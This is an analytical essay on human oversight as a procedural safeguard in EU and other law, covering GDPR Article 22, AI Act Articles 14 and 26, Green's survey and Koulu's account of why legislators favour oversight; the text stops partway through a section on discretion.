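# Human oversight as a procedural safeguard in law: why legal systems favour it and what it does not guarantee

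## Procedural safeguards and the laws that require a human

In the law on automated decisions, human oversight means that a person reviews or supervises what software decides or recommends, or has the power to reverse it. Public bodies and companies use such software to assess welfare claims, score loan applicants, rank job candidates, advise judges on pretrial release and match faces in police footage. The term "automated decision-making system" covers both software that decides by itself and software that only produces a score or recommendation for an official or employee to act on.

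Legislators in many countries have permitted these uses on condition that a human takes part. The best-known of these laws come from the European Union. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted significant decisions that software makes alone. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the EU published in July 2024, requires the makers and users of certain systems to arrange human supervision, although those duties do not apply yet. Canada, Kenya and Washington State, among others, have their own rules.

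All of these rules govern how a decision is made but mostly leave open what it should be. The dispute over human oversight arises from this gap, and concerns both whether people can do the job of overseeing decisions and whether it is the right job to give them.

### A refused welfare claim

Suppose a city's benefits office refuses a woman's claim for housing support. Its software compared her declared income with tax records and put her above the income limit.

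A right to a review might help her. It would require an official to reopen the file, hear what she has to say and give reasons for the outcome. This is a procedural safeguard, a rule about how an authority must reach its decision. A substantive standard determines what the right decision is, for example that every resident whose household income over the last three months fell below a stated amount qualifies for support. It applies equally whether an official, a computer or a committee makes the decision.

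Now suppose the tax records count a one-off redundancy payment as regular income, so the refusal is a mistake. The claimant still qualifies under the rules, even if three officials review the refusal and agree with it. But the office has satisfied her right to a review once an official has reopened the file, heard her and given reasons, whatever that official concludes. If the software instead reruns the calculation overnight with better data and pays her, she receives the money she is entitled to but not the review she asked for.

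Substantive standards can also apply to the software itself. A legislature could forbid systems that disadvantage claimants of one ethnic origin, cap the share of eligible claimants whom a system may wrongly refuse, or rule out automation for a given purpose. The AI Act contains some standards of this sort. For instance, it prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, and a public body that used such a system would break the law even if a human supervised it.

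Substantive and procedural rules each do little alone. Claimants need a procedure to enforce an entitlement, and a reviewer with no standard to apply has little to review against. Most statutes therefore combine the two. But a requirement of human oversight is, by itself, only procedural. It places a person in the process but does not limit how many eligible claimants may go unpaid.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

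Human oversight can take several forms. A human is *in the loop* when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. In the benefits office, the software would draft refusals and an official would have to sign each one. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In that case the software would send the letters, and an official with a dashboard could stop a single letter or the whole run.

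*In command* is a looser idea. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, used the term in its 2019 ethics guidelines for the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its wider social effects, and to decide when and how to use the system. The head of the benefits agency who lets the software handle renewals but not first claims is in command in this sense, though she may never see an individual file.

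These labels describe a person's position in the process, not how well they do the job, so an official who signs several hundred refusals a day without opening the files still counts as "in the loop".

Another arrangement, common in data protection law, fits the labels badly. The software's decision takes effect, and a person reviews it only if the individual asks. Ben Green (2022) calls this post hoc human intervention in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He uses "human oversight" only for human judgment about a specific prediction or decision, such as a judge's choice whether to follow a risk score in a bail case. His definition excludes public task forces and citizens' councils that govern algorithms in general, and it would also exclude most of what the Expert Group meant by command.

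An overseer also differs from a person who decides afresh. The overseer considers whether to let the system's output stand. Someone who decides afresh goes back to the evidence and reaches their own conclusion, as a tribunal does when it rehears a case, and treats the software's output as one piece of evidence at most. In the housing claimant's case, an overseer may confirm that the income figure on the screen exceeds the limit, while an official who starts again from her payslips is more likely to come across the redundancy payment. Legal texts often leave it unclear which of the two they require, and the GDPR's phrase "human intervention" could cover either.

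When an overseer departs from the system's output, the usual word is *override*. It implies nothing about whether the departure was correct.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone housing support plainly has such an effect, while choosing which advertisement to show them usually does not. The article expressly includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. It does not apply where an official really makes the decision and only uses software for advice, so its reach depends heavily on how courts and regulators interpret "solely".

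Despite this right, an organisation may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards under Article 22(3), including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) prohibits automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards are again required.

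Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision before it is made. If no one does, and one of the exceptions permits full automation, a person may intervene afterwards at the individual's request.

The guarantee of human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR covers only decisions based on contract or consent. A benefits office will normally rely on legislation instead, since it has no contract with the housing claimant and cannot sensibly make her consent a condition of help. For decisions that a law authorises, the GDPR requires "suitable measures" and leaves the authorising law to specify them. A welfare claimant therefore has to look to national law for the right to human intervention that someone refused by an online lender has directly under the GDPR.

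National laws on solely automated decisions vary a good deal. Green counted eight member states, plus the United Kingdom, that specifically addressed such decisions when they implemented the GDPR. France, Germany and the Netherlands distinguished particular public-sector and private-sector settings. Ireland and the UK set out detailed procedures for any automated decision they allowed, and Slovenia called for an impact assessment in advance. A separate EU directive places similar restrictions on police and criminal justice authorities.

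### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, whether or not the software decides alone. This category includes AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *The Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm NautaDutilh, gives medical devices and radio equipment as examples. The category also includes stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, creditworthiness and access to essential services. That list covers software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

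Article 14 requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or places it on the market, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This includes giving it a suitable interface. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for its customer to carry out, or both.

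Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them:

- to understand its capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- to interpret the output correctly;
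- to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article prescribes how many people must be involved only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

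Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the running example this is the benefits office. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and report the matter.

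Each organisation is responsible for the parts of oversight it controls. The software company can repair a screen that hides where an income figure came from, which a benefits office cannot easily do, while the office decides how many files an official has to get through in a day. The quality of oversight therefore depends on both organisations, and one may do its part while the other does not.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these articles give the claimant no right to demand that a human look at her case. They also contain no general duty to check every output. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse a refusal, but a person on the loop can reverse very few and still meet that requirement. However, the articles cover the large class of systems that only advise, to which Article 22 typically does not apply. Both laws can apply to the same office at once.

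### Forty-one documents, three approaches

The European texts belong to a wider pattern, which Green surveyed. He collected 41 documents containing an official mandate or guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents on two controversial American applications (risk assessment in criminal justice and a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania). He sorted them by the central principle each one emphasised.

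| Approach | Documents | Type of document | Example outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 laws or bills | Kenya's data protection law |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 pieces of guidance, 10 documents on American risk tools | Canada's directive on automated decisions |
| Ask for "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 pieces of guidance | Washington State's facial recognition law |

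The laws that restrict solely automated decisions largely descend from the GDPR. Kenya's, from 2019, contains a default prohibition much like the European one, as do those of Argentina, Mauritius and South Africa. Laws in Bahrain and Uganda and a proposal in Québec prohibited nothing outright and instead required protections for the people affected. Twelve of the documents in this group explicitly include a right to human intervention after the event. Seven do not, South Africa's among them. (Those figures add up to 19, one short of Green's own total for the group.)

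Some documents stress the official's discretion. One is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies. The 2021 version that Green quotes requires human intervention at specific points and a final decision made by a human, but only for decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact.

Most of the documents in this group come from developers, agencies and courts that were explaining why a contested tool was acceptable. Allegheny County's tool predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and call screeners see the prediction when they decide which reports to investigate. The county stressed that supervisors keep "full discretion" over those decisions. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS score for criminal defendants, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and wrote that staff should override it where appropriate. The supreme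 courts of Indiana, in *Malenchik* (2010), and Wisconsin, in *Loomis* (2016), accepted risk scores in sentencing on the basis that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

Washington State's 2020 law illustrates the third approach in the table. State and local agencies may use facial recognition for decisions with serious consequences only if people with training and the authority to change the outcome give those decisions "meaningful human review". The word "meaningful" responds to a loophole in laws that restrict only fully automated decisions. An agency can escape such laws by having somebody click "approve".

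Green finds that none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but he identifies three components in them. The human must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. One of the seven is the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the final text has similar requirements. The power to disregard or reverse an output in Article 14(4) corresponds to the authority to disagree, the provisions on limitations and interpretation correspond to understanding, and the provision on automation bias corresponds to weighing all the relevant information. The Act also divides the work between provider and deployer.

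Green found his documents through searches, the academic literature and news coverage, so his counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern just two American uses of algorithms, which inflates the count in that row. The survey is from 2022, and several of the items were bills or proposals at the time. It is better evidence of the wording lawmakers use than of how much of the world's law uses it. Green built the survey as the first half of a critique, because he doubts that any of these approaches provides the protection it is meant to provide.

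### The timetable in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 have been law since 2024 but do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In June 2026 the EU postponed both dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council, which represents member state governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

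One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, explains that a high-risk system that conforms to an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation. For now, a provider has only the general wording of Article 14 to work out what interface or stop procedure would satisfy it.

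The amendment left the structure of the high-risk regime alone. NautaDutilh describes the Act's risk classification, conformity checks and governance as intact. The amendment did soften a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must only support the development of that knowledge. Article 26 sets a separate, stricter requirement of competence for overseers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She writes as a critic of what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems, but her description fits the oversight duties well enough, because the amendment changed only their start date.

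Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but its wording is under negotiation. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus, on data law, that would rewrite its opening. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The Commission's version would state that a significant decision may rest solely on automated processing, but only on the grounds of contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.

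The reversal keeps the same three grounds, but AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, sees it as a move away from a general ban. The larger practical change is probably to the contract ground. On a strict reading of the current law, a lender cannot call automation "necessary" for a loan contract if a clerk could take the decision. The Commission would make the contract ground available whether or not a human could decide. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention remaining only as a formality. That is a forecast, and people would still have the right to ask for human intervention. But EDRi correctly identifies who would be affected: borrowers, job applicants and customers. The change would make little difference to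 a welfare claimant whose case falls under a national statute.

The Council has been more hesitant. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among the member states that seemed to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, appears to restore the sentence that gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But recital 38, part of its explanatory preamble, keeps the Commission's point about contracts, so the fact that a human could make a decision would not stop a company from automating it. Human intervention remains a minimum safeguard for decisions based on contract or consent.

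Member states' ambassadors agreed the final mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). By then, the public argument was about cookies, trade secrets, the definition of personal data and AI training. Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) mentions Article 22 in summarising the outcome. The June draft is therefore the better guide to the Council's position on it, though the wording may have changed since.

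Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) reported in late October that Parliament expected to reach one in February 2027. Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

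## Why human oversight appeals to legal systems

Researchers have doubted for decades that people are good at supervising machines, but legislators still require them to do it. In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, tried to explain why by comparing three EU policy documents from 2018 and 2019 with studies of how people monitor automated systems. The studies describe operators who get bored, trust the machine too much or stop noticing alarms, yet the policy documents presented oversight as an effective protection. Koulu suggested that policymakers might have false beliefs about what an overseer can do, or that the overseer might serve some purpose other than overseeing.

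Later in 2020 she turned to courts and public administration. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, describes human oversight as "an attractive, easily implementable and observable procedural safeguard" and warns that it could end up as an empty shell. Her reasons are scattered over the two articles. Put in order, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Fit. Lawyers think of legal decisions as the acts of persons, so adding an overseer leaves existing institutions almost as they were.
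2. Ease. A legislature can create a right to oversight, and engineers can build a screen or a stop button for it.
3. Observability. Logs and metadata can show afterwards that someone opened the file or clicked the button.
4. Political cost. Requiring an overseer spares lawmakers a dispute about what the software is for and who gains power from it.
5. Juridification. Once oversight is a binding legal concept, lawyers and judges deal mainly with criticism that accepts the concept.

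Human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it fits legal systems, is easy to introduce, can be observed and carries little political risk. Once adopted, it lasts partly because of juridification. None of these reasons depends on overseers catching mistakes, so lawmakers will tend to adopt oversight whether or not it works, and people may come to treat it as a value in itself.

### Fit: decisions as the acts of persons

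Much of procedural law imposes duties on whoever makes a decision. A judge must be impartial, and an official must hear the claimant and give reasons. If software takes over the decision, it is unclear who owes these duties. Having a human oversee the software seems to solve this problem. In the benefits office, the refusal letter still carries an official's name, and the claimant can still appeal in the usual way. Koulu therefore argues that lawyers would not have to rethink their concepts much if oversight became the main safeguard. She also thinks oversight suits the law for reasons beyond habit, because a human decision-maker can exercise discretion and give people the experience of being heard.

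An obvious difficulty with Koulu's premise is that the law already deals with decision-makers who are not human, such as companies and public bodies. When a city rejects an application for housing support, the decision legally belongs to the city, whichever official drafted it. Koulu acknowledges this, and treats the legal personality of companies as a sign of how far lawyers will go to keep up the fiction of a human actor. But on that reading, rules addressed to humans and rules addressed to organisations both support her premise, so it is hard to see what could count against it.

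The example of companies also weakens the explanation. If the law can attribute to a city a decision that no single official made, it can also attribute to the city a decision that its software made, even if nobody looked at the file. The premise explains fairly well why lawmakers want a legal person to be responsible, but not why they want an individual to review the output.

The idea of a human in the loop also came from engineering. Koulu traces it to American work on aviation safety after the Second World War. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed 11 statements about which tasks people do better than machines and which they do worse. People were better at judgment and improvisation, for example, and machines at speed and computation. Engineers used such lists to divide the work between pilot and equipment. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) named a related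 mistake the "MABA-MABA trap" (for "men are better at, machines are better at"). Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person, assuming that the strengths of the two will add up.

Article 14 of the AI Act, with its interface tools and stop button, looks closer to this engineering tradition than to the law on judges and officials. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* traces the Act's approach to product safety and data protection legislation. The Act has no chapter on public authorities and does not directly address several problems in administrative law, such as how an authority can give reasons for a decision produced by an opaque model. If this account is right, the Act may require oversight in the benefits office largely because it treats the office's software as a potentially dangerous product.

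Koulu's later work also suggests that human oversight fits into law less smoothly than it first appears. *User accounts* (Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson, 2024) examines how the terms "user" and "deployer" entered EU law from technology. It calls such borrowed terms "transplants, even irritants", because they have no settled meaning in public law. Public law traditionally concerns a powerful authority and a citizen who needs protection from it. Under the AI Act, the authority is a deployer, as a bank would be, and the definition of "deployer" hardly mentions the citizen.

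These two positions are compatible if the fit is mostly one of appearance. Koulu observes that automation moves decisions "upstream", from officials who meet claimants to the people who design the system. In the housing case, somebody decided months earlier that the software should take its income figures from the tax records. The official who signs the refusal had no part in that choice, though she still signs as before. Koulu also suggests that turning decision-makers into overseers may speed up their loss of discretion. Her premise therefore holds up best as a claim about legal form, because an overseer lets a legislature keep the appearance of an official decision while the official's job changes a great deal.

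### Ease: a short clause and a long task

Koulu argues that the political choices needed for oversight are relatively easy. A legislature establishes a right, and designers then find technical ways to implement it. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which she discusses in the second article, is an example. It outlined four forms of oversight, with examples. A human would always make any decision to reject a social security application. Software could reject a credit card application by itself, with human review available afterwards. An operator could monitor a system in use and stop it. Designers could also build in limits, such as having a driverless car hand control back to a person in certain situations. A legislature can put each of these into law in a sentence or two, and engineers know roughly what to build.

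The final AI Act is more demanding, requiring in *Article 14* that oversight be effective. A software company could add a "reverse this decision" button to the benefits system in an afternoon. Whether an official will press it when a redundancy payment has inflated someone's income depends on whether the screen shows where the figure came from, how long she has for each file, what she knows about tax records, and what her manager thinks of staff who reverse a lot of decisions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, identifies overseers' lack of competence and harmful incentives as two such weaknesses.

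Oversight is therefore easy to enact but hard to carry out. Koulu could accept this, because her claim is about what tempts lawmakers, and most of the difficulty falls on the providers and deployers who have to make Article 14 work, not on the EU institutions that adopted it.

Ease of enactment explains little of oversight's appeal by itself. A limit on errors can also be written as a short clause, such as "An authority may not wrongly refuse more than one eligible claim in a hundred", yet legislatures rarely write one. Koulu's explanation is that oversight seems simpler because officials can see whether someone has complied with it.

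### Observability: what an inspector can check

Software records what its users do, so an inspector who visits the benefits office can ask for the log and find that an official opened a given refusal at 10.42 and approved it at 10.43. Koulu notes that such traces make it easy to establish that a person was in the loop and "pressed the button, or ticked the box". A limit on wrongful refusals is much harder to police, especially for a regulator with a small staff, because the system does not record which refusals were wrong. Someone has to go back to the payslips to find out.

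European law requires more than a person clicking to approve a decision. Koulu cites guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR by the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's former advisory body on data protection, under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A log entry provides little evidence of either.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) challenges the idea that legal systems favour human oversight because compliance is easy to verify. It distinguishes requirements that auditors can test by familiar methods from those that they cannot. Auditors can check documentation, cybersecurity, data protection and the accuracy of a system's outputs against standards and thresholds, but the paper's key example of a requirement that resists such testing is effective human oversight. On this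 view, lawmakers who cared most about verification would rely on accuracy thresholds and be suspicious of oversight. The AI Act contains requirements on both accuracy and oversight.

Koulu's premise is thus true of oversight only in the sense that a person was present and acted, not in the sense that the AI Act requires. The premise can still help explain why oversight is attractive if authorities accept evidence that a person was present as proof that the oversight was effective. Koulu fears this outcome when she describes a mechanism that is easy to verify after the event but "empty of meaning". Nobody yet knows how the authorities will behave, because they have not begun to enforce Article 14.

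Procedures other than human oversight also leave records. *Beyond Human Oversight*, a book chapter on automated decisions in public administration, argues that legislators should make quality management systems mandatory instead of relying so heavily on overseers. Quality management means an organisation's routines for testing its work, finding faults and correcting them. Its test reports are about as easy to inspect as a log of an overseer's clicks. Ease and observability may therefore explain why lawmakers like procedural safeguards in general, but of Koulu's premises, only fit gives a reason to prefer human oversight to other procedures.

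### Political cost: Laudon's reformers

Suppose the city council had to decide, before buying its benefits software, whether the main aim was to pay more eligible tenants or to catch more ineligible ones, and how many wrongful refusals it would tolerate. Tenants' groups and the finance department would probably disagree. If the council promises that an official will review every refusal, it can buy the software without settling either question.

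Koulu writes that human oversight looks especially attractive when the alternative is a "grueling" public debate about technological change and existing imbalances of power. She refers to Kenneth Laudon's *Computers and Bureaucratic Reform* (1974), a study of computing in American city government. In her account, Laudon found that the administrative reformers of the 1960s and 1970s saw computers as a way to move towards a rational and effective bureaucracy without fighting over political objectives or redistributing power.

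Another of Laudon's findings suggests that somebody still settled the avoided questions about what the computers were for, with or without a public debate. Computer projects tended to focus on saving money, increasing central control and watching employees when a central authority outside the organisation set the objectives, and on the quality of internal work when the organisation set its own.

Laudon's evidence supports Koulu's premise only by analogy, because the reformers he studied avoided conflict by introducing computers, whereas the lawmakers she describes avoid it by promising to supervise them. She cites him for comparison and offers no evidence that any legislature chose oversight to avoid conflict. Some plausibly did, but showing it would take drafts, minutes or interviews, and her articles use none of these.

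In some cases, lawmakers also clearly did not avoid the argument, as with the AI Act's ban on some kinds of social scoring. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto point out that EU law sometimes limits automation itself, by reserving a task for humans or forbidding it altogether. A legislature that does this has taken a position on what software may be used for. A defender of Koulu could reply that bans cover a handful of uses, and that lawmakers use oversight for the much larger number they allow. That seems fair, but it turns the premise into a claim about what lawmakers usually do.

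Oversight can be contentious too, as in the dispute over rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. But that dispute has mostly been about when a company may automate a decision and whether people keep their right to human intervention. Participants have said much less about whether a human who intervenes will get the decision right, which is roughly what Koulu's last premise would predict.

### Juridification: arguing inside the concept

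Juridification is the translation of a political or ethical idea into binding legal concepts. Koulu describes it as a handover from the political system to the legal system. Politicians debate society's aims and reach a compromise, which becomes a statute. Judges and lawyers then interpret and apply the statute, with little room to ask whether its aim made sense. Koulu argues that lawyers recognise as valid only what legal theorists call "immanent critique", which is criticism that accepts the law's own logic. The translation also hides that the original idea involved a choice between values.

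If Articles 14 and 26 already applied to the housing claimant's case, her lawyer could argue that the official lacked training, that the office gave him no authority to reverse a refusal, or that the screen did not show the source of the income figure. These arguments concern whether the oversight met the legal requirements, and a judge would know how to assess them. The lawyer would find it much harder to use those articles to argue that no official could do this job well, or that the city should not have automated the decision.

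Events since 2020 support part of this argument. When Koulu wrote her first article, human oversight of AI was a principle in voluntary ethics guidelines. She warned that it would be harder to challenge once legislators had built rights and duties on it. The Commission proposed making it binding in 2021, and it became law in 2024. When the EU reopened the AI Act in 2026, it postponed the oversight duties but did not otherwise change them. Juridification may have put the concept beyond dispute, or lawmakers may still have thought the rule was a good one.

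Some criticism from outside the law does enter it, however. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, a concept that comes from research on how people use machines and is among the main reasons to doubt that overseers are reliable. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call it an "extra-juridical concept" and examine the legal consequences of writing it into the Act. Its inclusion is evidence against any strong version of Koulu's premise, because researchers' doubts about overseers evidently reached the drafters.

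The drafters' response to those doubts gives Koulu's argument more support. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, so a finding that casts doubt on human oversight becomes another thing for the overseer to keep in mind. The drafters accepted the criticism but kept the basic arrangement, which is very close to what Koulu means by immanent critique.

Lawyers can also argue from more than the wording of one article. As Verfassungsblog notes, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the need for safeguards is greater where an interference with fundamental rights comes from an automated process. The claimant's lawyer could use that principle to argue that the system violates her rights whatever the official does. This would be an ordinary legal argument, and if it succeeded, it could end the use of the whole system. Parliaments can also repeal laws they have enacted. Juridification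 probably makes it harder to question human oversight as such, especially in individual cases, but not impossible.

### From attraction to "a value in itself"

Koulu's conclusion is stronger than her premises support. She identifies reasons for lawmakers to adopt oversight that have nothing to do with its effects, but it does not follow that the effects play no part. A minister may like oversight because it is easy to enact and also sincerely believe that it protects claimants. To show that lawmakers would adopt it "whether or not it works", Koulu would have to show that evidence of failure would not change their minds.

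Koulu offers two explanations for the mismatch between research and policy. Policymakers may simply overrate what overseers can do, in which case better information might change the rules, leaving little for the five premises to explain. Or the overseer may serve another purpose, and information alone would change nothing. She leans towards the second explanation, and suggests that humans are in the loop to provide legitimacy. But her evidence does not establish which is correct, and both could be true of different people in the same ministry.

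In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu uses the phrase "a value in itself" for a safeguard that people still value after it has stopped protecting anyone, and that serves as a "stand-in justification" for automating more decisions. In the benefits office, for example, the council might approve automated refusals because an official will check them. If refusals then increase without more officials to check them, each official will have less time per file, but the council can still point to the check when it proposes to automate the next benefit.

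Someone might also value oversight apart from its results, because they think it is degrading to leave a serious decision about a person to a machine, even an accurate one. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, examines the role of dignity in data protection law on automated decisions, and looks for the roots of current disputes in the history of different information societies. An explanation based on dignity would rival Koulu's. If dignity motivates these laws, lawmakers who are indifferent to error rates may be acting on a moral view rather than being misled by an empty formality.

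The two explanations also lead to different expectations. Lawyers everywhere think of decisions as the acts of persons, and logs work the same way in every country, so Koulu's premises would suggest that most legal systems favour oversight to a similar degree. An explanation from political history would suggest marked differences between them. Green's survey includes similarly worded laws from several continents, but many of them follow the GDPR, so the similarity does not settle the matter in Koulu's favour. Kenya's legislators, for example, may have found oversight attractive for the reasons Koulu gives, or they may have copied a well-known European text.

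Legal systems do not always favour human involvement. Crootof and colleagues argue that law regularly affects whether humans stay in the loop or leave it. In *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), which Koulu quotes, Jones argues that lawmakers tend to respond to problems with automation by inserting or removing a person, and that the result often backfires. In Finland, public authorities may automate only decisions that need no case-by-case discretion, so they must sort types of decision in advance instead of placing an overseer behind each one. Lawmakers therefore seem to treat human involvement as something to adjust, and for automated decisions about individuals they have mostly increased it.

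### An interpretation and how to test it

Koulu's explanation is an interpretation of policy texts. Her first article uses "What's the Problem Represented to Be?", a method developed by the political scientist Carol Bacchi, in which the analyst works backwards from a proposed solution to the problem it presupposes. If the solution is to put a human in control, for example, the presupposed problem is presumably technology out of control. The method can bring out assumptions that the writers never stated, and Koulu uses it to ask what the EU documents leave out. By design, it does not cover what the drafters believed or wanted. It can therefore support the claim that the texts present oversight as self-evidently protective, but it cannot establish that anyone adopted oversight because it was easy or politically convenient.

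The choice of texts also limits the explanation. The first article examines two Commission communications and the Expert Group's ethics guidelines. All three were written after the EU adopted Article 22 of the GDPR, its best-known rule on human involvement, so they cannot show why the legislators of 2016 wanted it. The second article adds later policy papers and draws on older research about computers in organisations, but it does not study a legislature at work. Koulu states that her analysis assumes human oversight often fails in repetitive monitoring, and she qualifies most of her conclusions with "may" or "perhaps".

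Other evidence could test the argument. Drafting records might show that legislators asked how well overseers perform and changed the rules in response, which would count against it. So would an EU decision to drop oversight for some use after studies found that it did no good there. Comparing policy areas would also help. If observability matters as much as Koulu thinks, lawmakers should rely on oversight more where errors are harder to count. And if authorities routinely refused to accept logs once Article 14 applies, and asked deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, the fear of an empty shell would look exaggerated.

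Later scholars have mostly extended the argument without testing it. Schwemer and Koivisto find that a human in the loop is the EU's primary safeguard against the risks of automation in the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. They ask whether this might be because modern law struggles to regulate anything non-human without a human intermediary, which generalises Koulu's premise about fit. In a summary of her work published by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Koivisto writes of a "naïve human exceptionalism" in legal thinking and proposes treating both officials and software as legal technologies. She and Koulu are colleagues and co-authors at Helsinki, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

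Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, go furthest, maintaining that human oversight is impossible from a technical point of view. Citing Koulu, they call it an "institutionalized fiction" that symbolises human control. They argue from media theory and an art installation that AI systems work on strings of values people cannot see, so an overseer can learn little about what the system is doing from the image on her screen. The claim that oversight is impossible is too strong, because an official can notice that a redundancy payment is not a salary without seeing inside the software. Santuber and colleagues themselves mention studies in which people identified the mistakes of automated systems.

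Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, writes that law's "reflex is often towards the human" as automation spreads, but that it is unclear what the overseer is there to achieve. The literature offers several goals, including better system performance, respect for human agency and clarity about who is responsible. Goldenfein finds the efficacy and value of these rationales difficult to demonstrate. He doubts the moral reasons for wanting a human as well as the practical ones, whereas Koulu thinks a human decision-maker can contribute something that a legal system needs.

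## What a human decision-maker is thought to add

Koulu identifies two human elements of legal decisions that seem worth keeping, the decision-maker's discretion and the encounter between the decision-maker and the person whose case it is. Other writers value being given reasons by someone who has considered the case, and being judged by someone who could be in the same position. These are better reasons for wanting a human than that oversight is easy to enact or produces a tidy log. But the writers who defend them mostly have in mind a person who makes the decision, and a law on human oversight may provide only a supervisor.

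Suppose a benefits office employs a caseworker and an overseer. The caseworker meets a housing claimant, asks about her income, reads her payslips and decides the claim. The overseer works through a queue of recommended refusals, each with a few figures and two buttons, "approve" and "change". Both have the legal power to pay the claimant.

Nevada has planned to move its unemployment benefits referees from deciding cases themselves to overseeing a tool's recommendations. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes the tool, which would take in hearing transcripts and evidence, recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim, and provide its own analysis. The referee would sign each recommendation she agreed with. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the process from three hours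 to five minutes. The referee would keep her formal power to decide, but she would have far less time to use it, and only disagreement would lead to an investigation.

### Discretion in unusual cases

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves to the person applying it. According to Koulu, it lets officials apply general rules sensibly to particular circumstances and lets courts renew the law through precedents. It can also lead to arbitrary decisions, so legal systems try to leave officials enough freedom to be reasonable while holding them to fair procedures.

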